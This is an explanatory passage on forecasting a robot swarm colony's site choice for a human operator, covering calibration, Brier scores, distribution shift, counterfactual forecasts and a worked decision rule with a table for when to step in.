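A forecast for an operator could fit on one line: "If left alone: A 70%, B 25%, no decision within ten minutes 5%. Quorum expected in two to five minutes." It includes the chance of no decision because some colonies get stuck, and gives a range of times to allow for near ties.

Software could produce such a forecast without a neural network by copying the colony's current state into a simulator and running it forward many times. A forecast of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 runs and about 3 with 1,000. A learned forecast is worth having only if it is faster than simulation or about as accurate with less computing. Both approaches need the colony's current state, which the operator's software doesn't fully know because robots report only at the hub. The simulator would have to start from many plausible guesses about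 the robots away from the hub, which would make the forecast less certain.

The percentages also have to be well calibrated, meaning that options shown at 70% go on to win about 70% of the time. None of the papers checks this. Good calibration isn't enough, either. In the 500 trials with two sites, a display that always showed a 70% chance of success would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, where lower is better, can separate such a forecast from a more informative one. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). The constant forecast scores 0.21, while one that correctly gave 95% in half of the runs and 45% in the other half would score 0.15.

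The 2025 classifier's probabilities can easily mislead an operator, because it outputs one for "fast" and one for "slow" but learned labels based on the average time from each state. Suppose that eight runs out of ten finish in 200 transitions and the other two take 1,300. The average is 420, so the correct label is "slow", even though 80% of runs are fast. An operator who saw "slow, 95%" would expect to have time to make a correction, but usually there wouldn't be enough.

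Another danger is that the operator can create conditions unfamiliar to the forecasting model. The typical training states came from colonies that nobody was guiding. If an operator repeatedly commands robots to go to one site, a few dozen of them may put the colony in a state it would rarely reach by itself, just when the operator is most likely to consult the forecast. Jain and colleagues suggest first checking whether a state resembles the training data and then choosing a specialised model. Work on self-assessment in robots offers related safeguards. The robots in Cao et al. (2023) track whether the assumptions behind their algorithms still hold and use this to judge their chance of success. The project *Quantifying and communicating in situ changes to robot competency* recomputes a robot's forecast when observations drift away from what its model predicted. A colony display could at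 least grey out its percentages when this happens.

A forecast trained on unguided colonies predicts what will happen if the operator does nothing. If it gives option A a 90% chance and the operator then successfully backs B, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Training on guided colonies could be worse, because if past operators usually rescued good options that had fallen behind, the software would learn to give such options a high chance, and an operator reassured by the forecast might not step in. The display should therefore show one forecast for doing nothing and another for each available command.

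No published user study appears to have tested a graph-based forecast of a colony's choice. In the closest experiment, by Bhagat Smith and colleagues, the display predicted the effect of commands with a much simpler formula and did not clearly improve accuracy. Operators with summary icons already answered up to 90% of questions about the colonies' next stage correctly, so a forecast may help more with hard decisions and timing. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes a "Swarm Decision Guidance Assistant" under development, part of a system meant to let one or two people manage hundreds of robots. What to show these operators is still a major research question for the team.

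### A rule for stepping in

Even a perfect forecast of the colony's choice doesn't settle whether to change it. The rule below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The colony is heading for A and the operator believes that B is better. Stepping in pays if B is likelier than A to be the best option, by enough to repay the delay:

$$\text{gain} = (f_1 - f_0)(q_B - q_A)V - c\,(t_1 - t_0)$$

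Here $f_0$ is B's chance of winning if the operator does nothing, and $f_1$ is its chance after the command. The expected times to a quorum in the two cases are $t_0$ and $t_1$. The forecast provides all four. $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the chances that A and B, respectively, are the better option, $V$ is the value of getting the better option rather than the other, and $c$ is the value lost per minute of delay.

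Suppose the command raises B's chance of being chosen from 10% to 90% but takes two extra minutes. The better option is worth 100 points more than the other, and each extra minute subtracts 5 points. The command makes up for the 10 points lost to the delay only if B is at least 12.5 percentage points more likely than A to be the better option.

Whether the operator should step in depends on what the operator knows. Suppose the colony is heading for A, the operator's map marks B as the best site, and colonies at this stage are heading for the best site 70% of the time. If the map has probability $r$ of being right, its errors are independent of the robots' errors, and A and B were equally likely to be best at the start, then the odds that B rather than A is best are $0.3r$ to $0.7(1-r)$.

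| Chance that the map is right | Chance that B is best | Gain from stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | +37 |
| 80% | 63% | +11 |
| 75% | 56% | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | −10 |
| 50% | 30% | −42 |

An operator who believes the map is 90% likely to be right will step in and expect to gain 37 points. If the map is out of date and no better than a coin toss, the same command loses 42 points on average, even though the colony and the forecast are unchanged. People can sometimes catch such an error, as many participants in the beacon experiment did, but the rule cannot detect it.

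The calculation also fails if the operator's opinion comes from the robots' own reports. The colony has already used that evidence, so counting it again as independent support for B would overstate the benefit of stepping in. The operator needs to have information the robots lack, or to see that they are making a known kind of mistake, such as favouring a nearby site.

Delay can also change whether the operator should step in. If the operator waits until the command can raise B's chance only from 10% to 30%, the gain with a 90% reliable map falls from 37 points to about 2. The map would then have to be right at least 87.5% of the time to justify the command, compared with 75% earlier. A display could show this break-even figure directly, so the operator would only have to judge how reliable the map is, which the software can't do.
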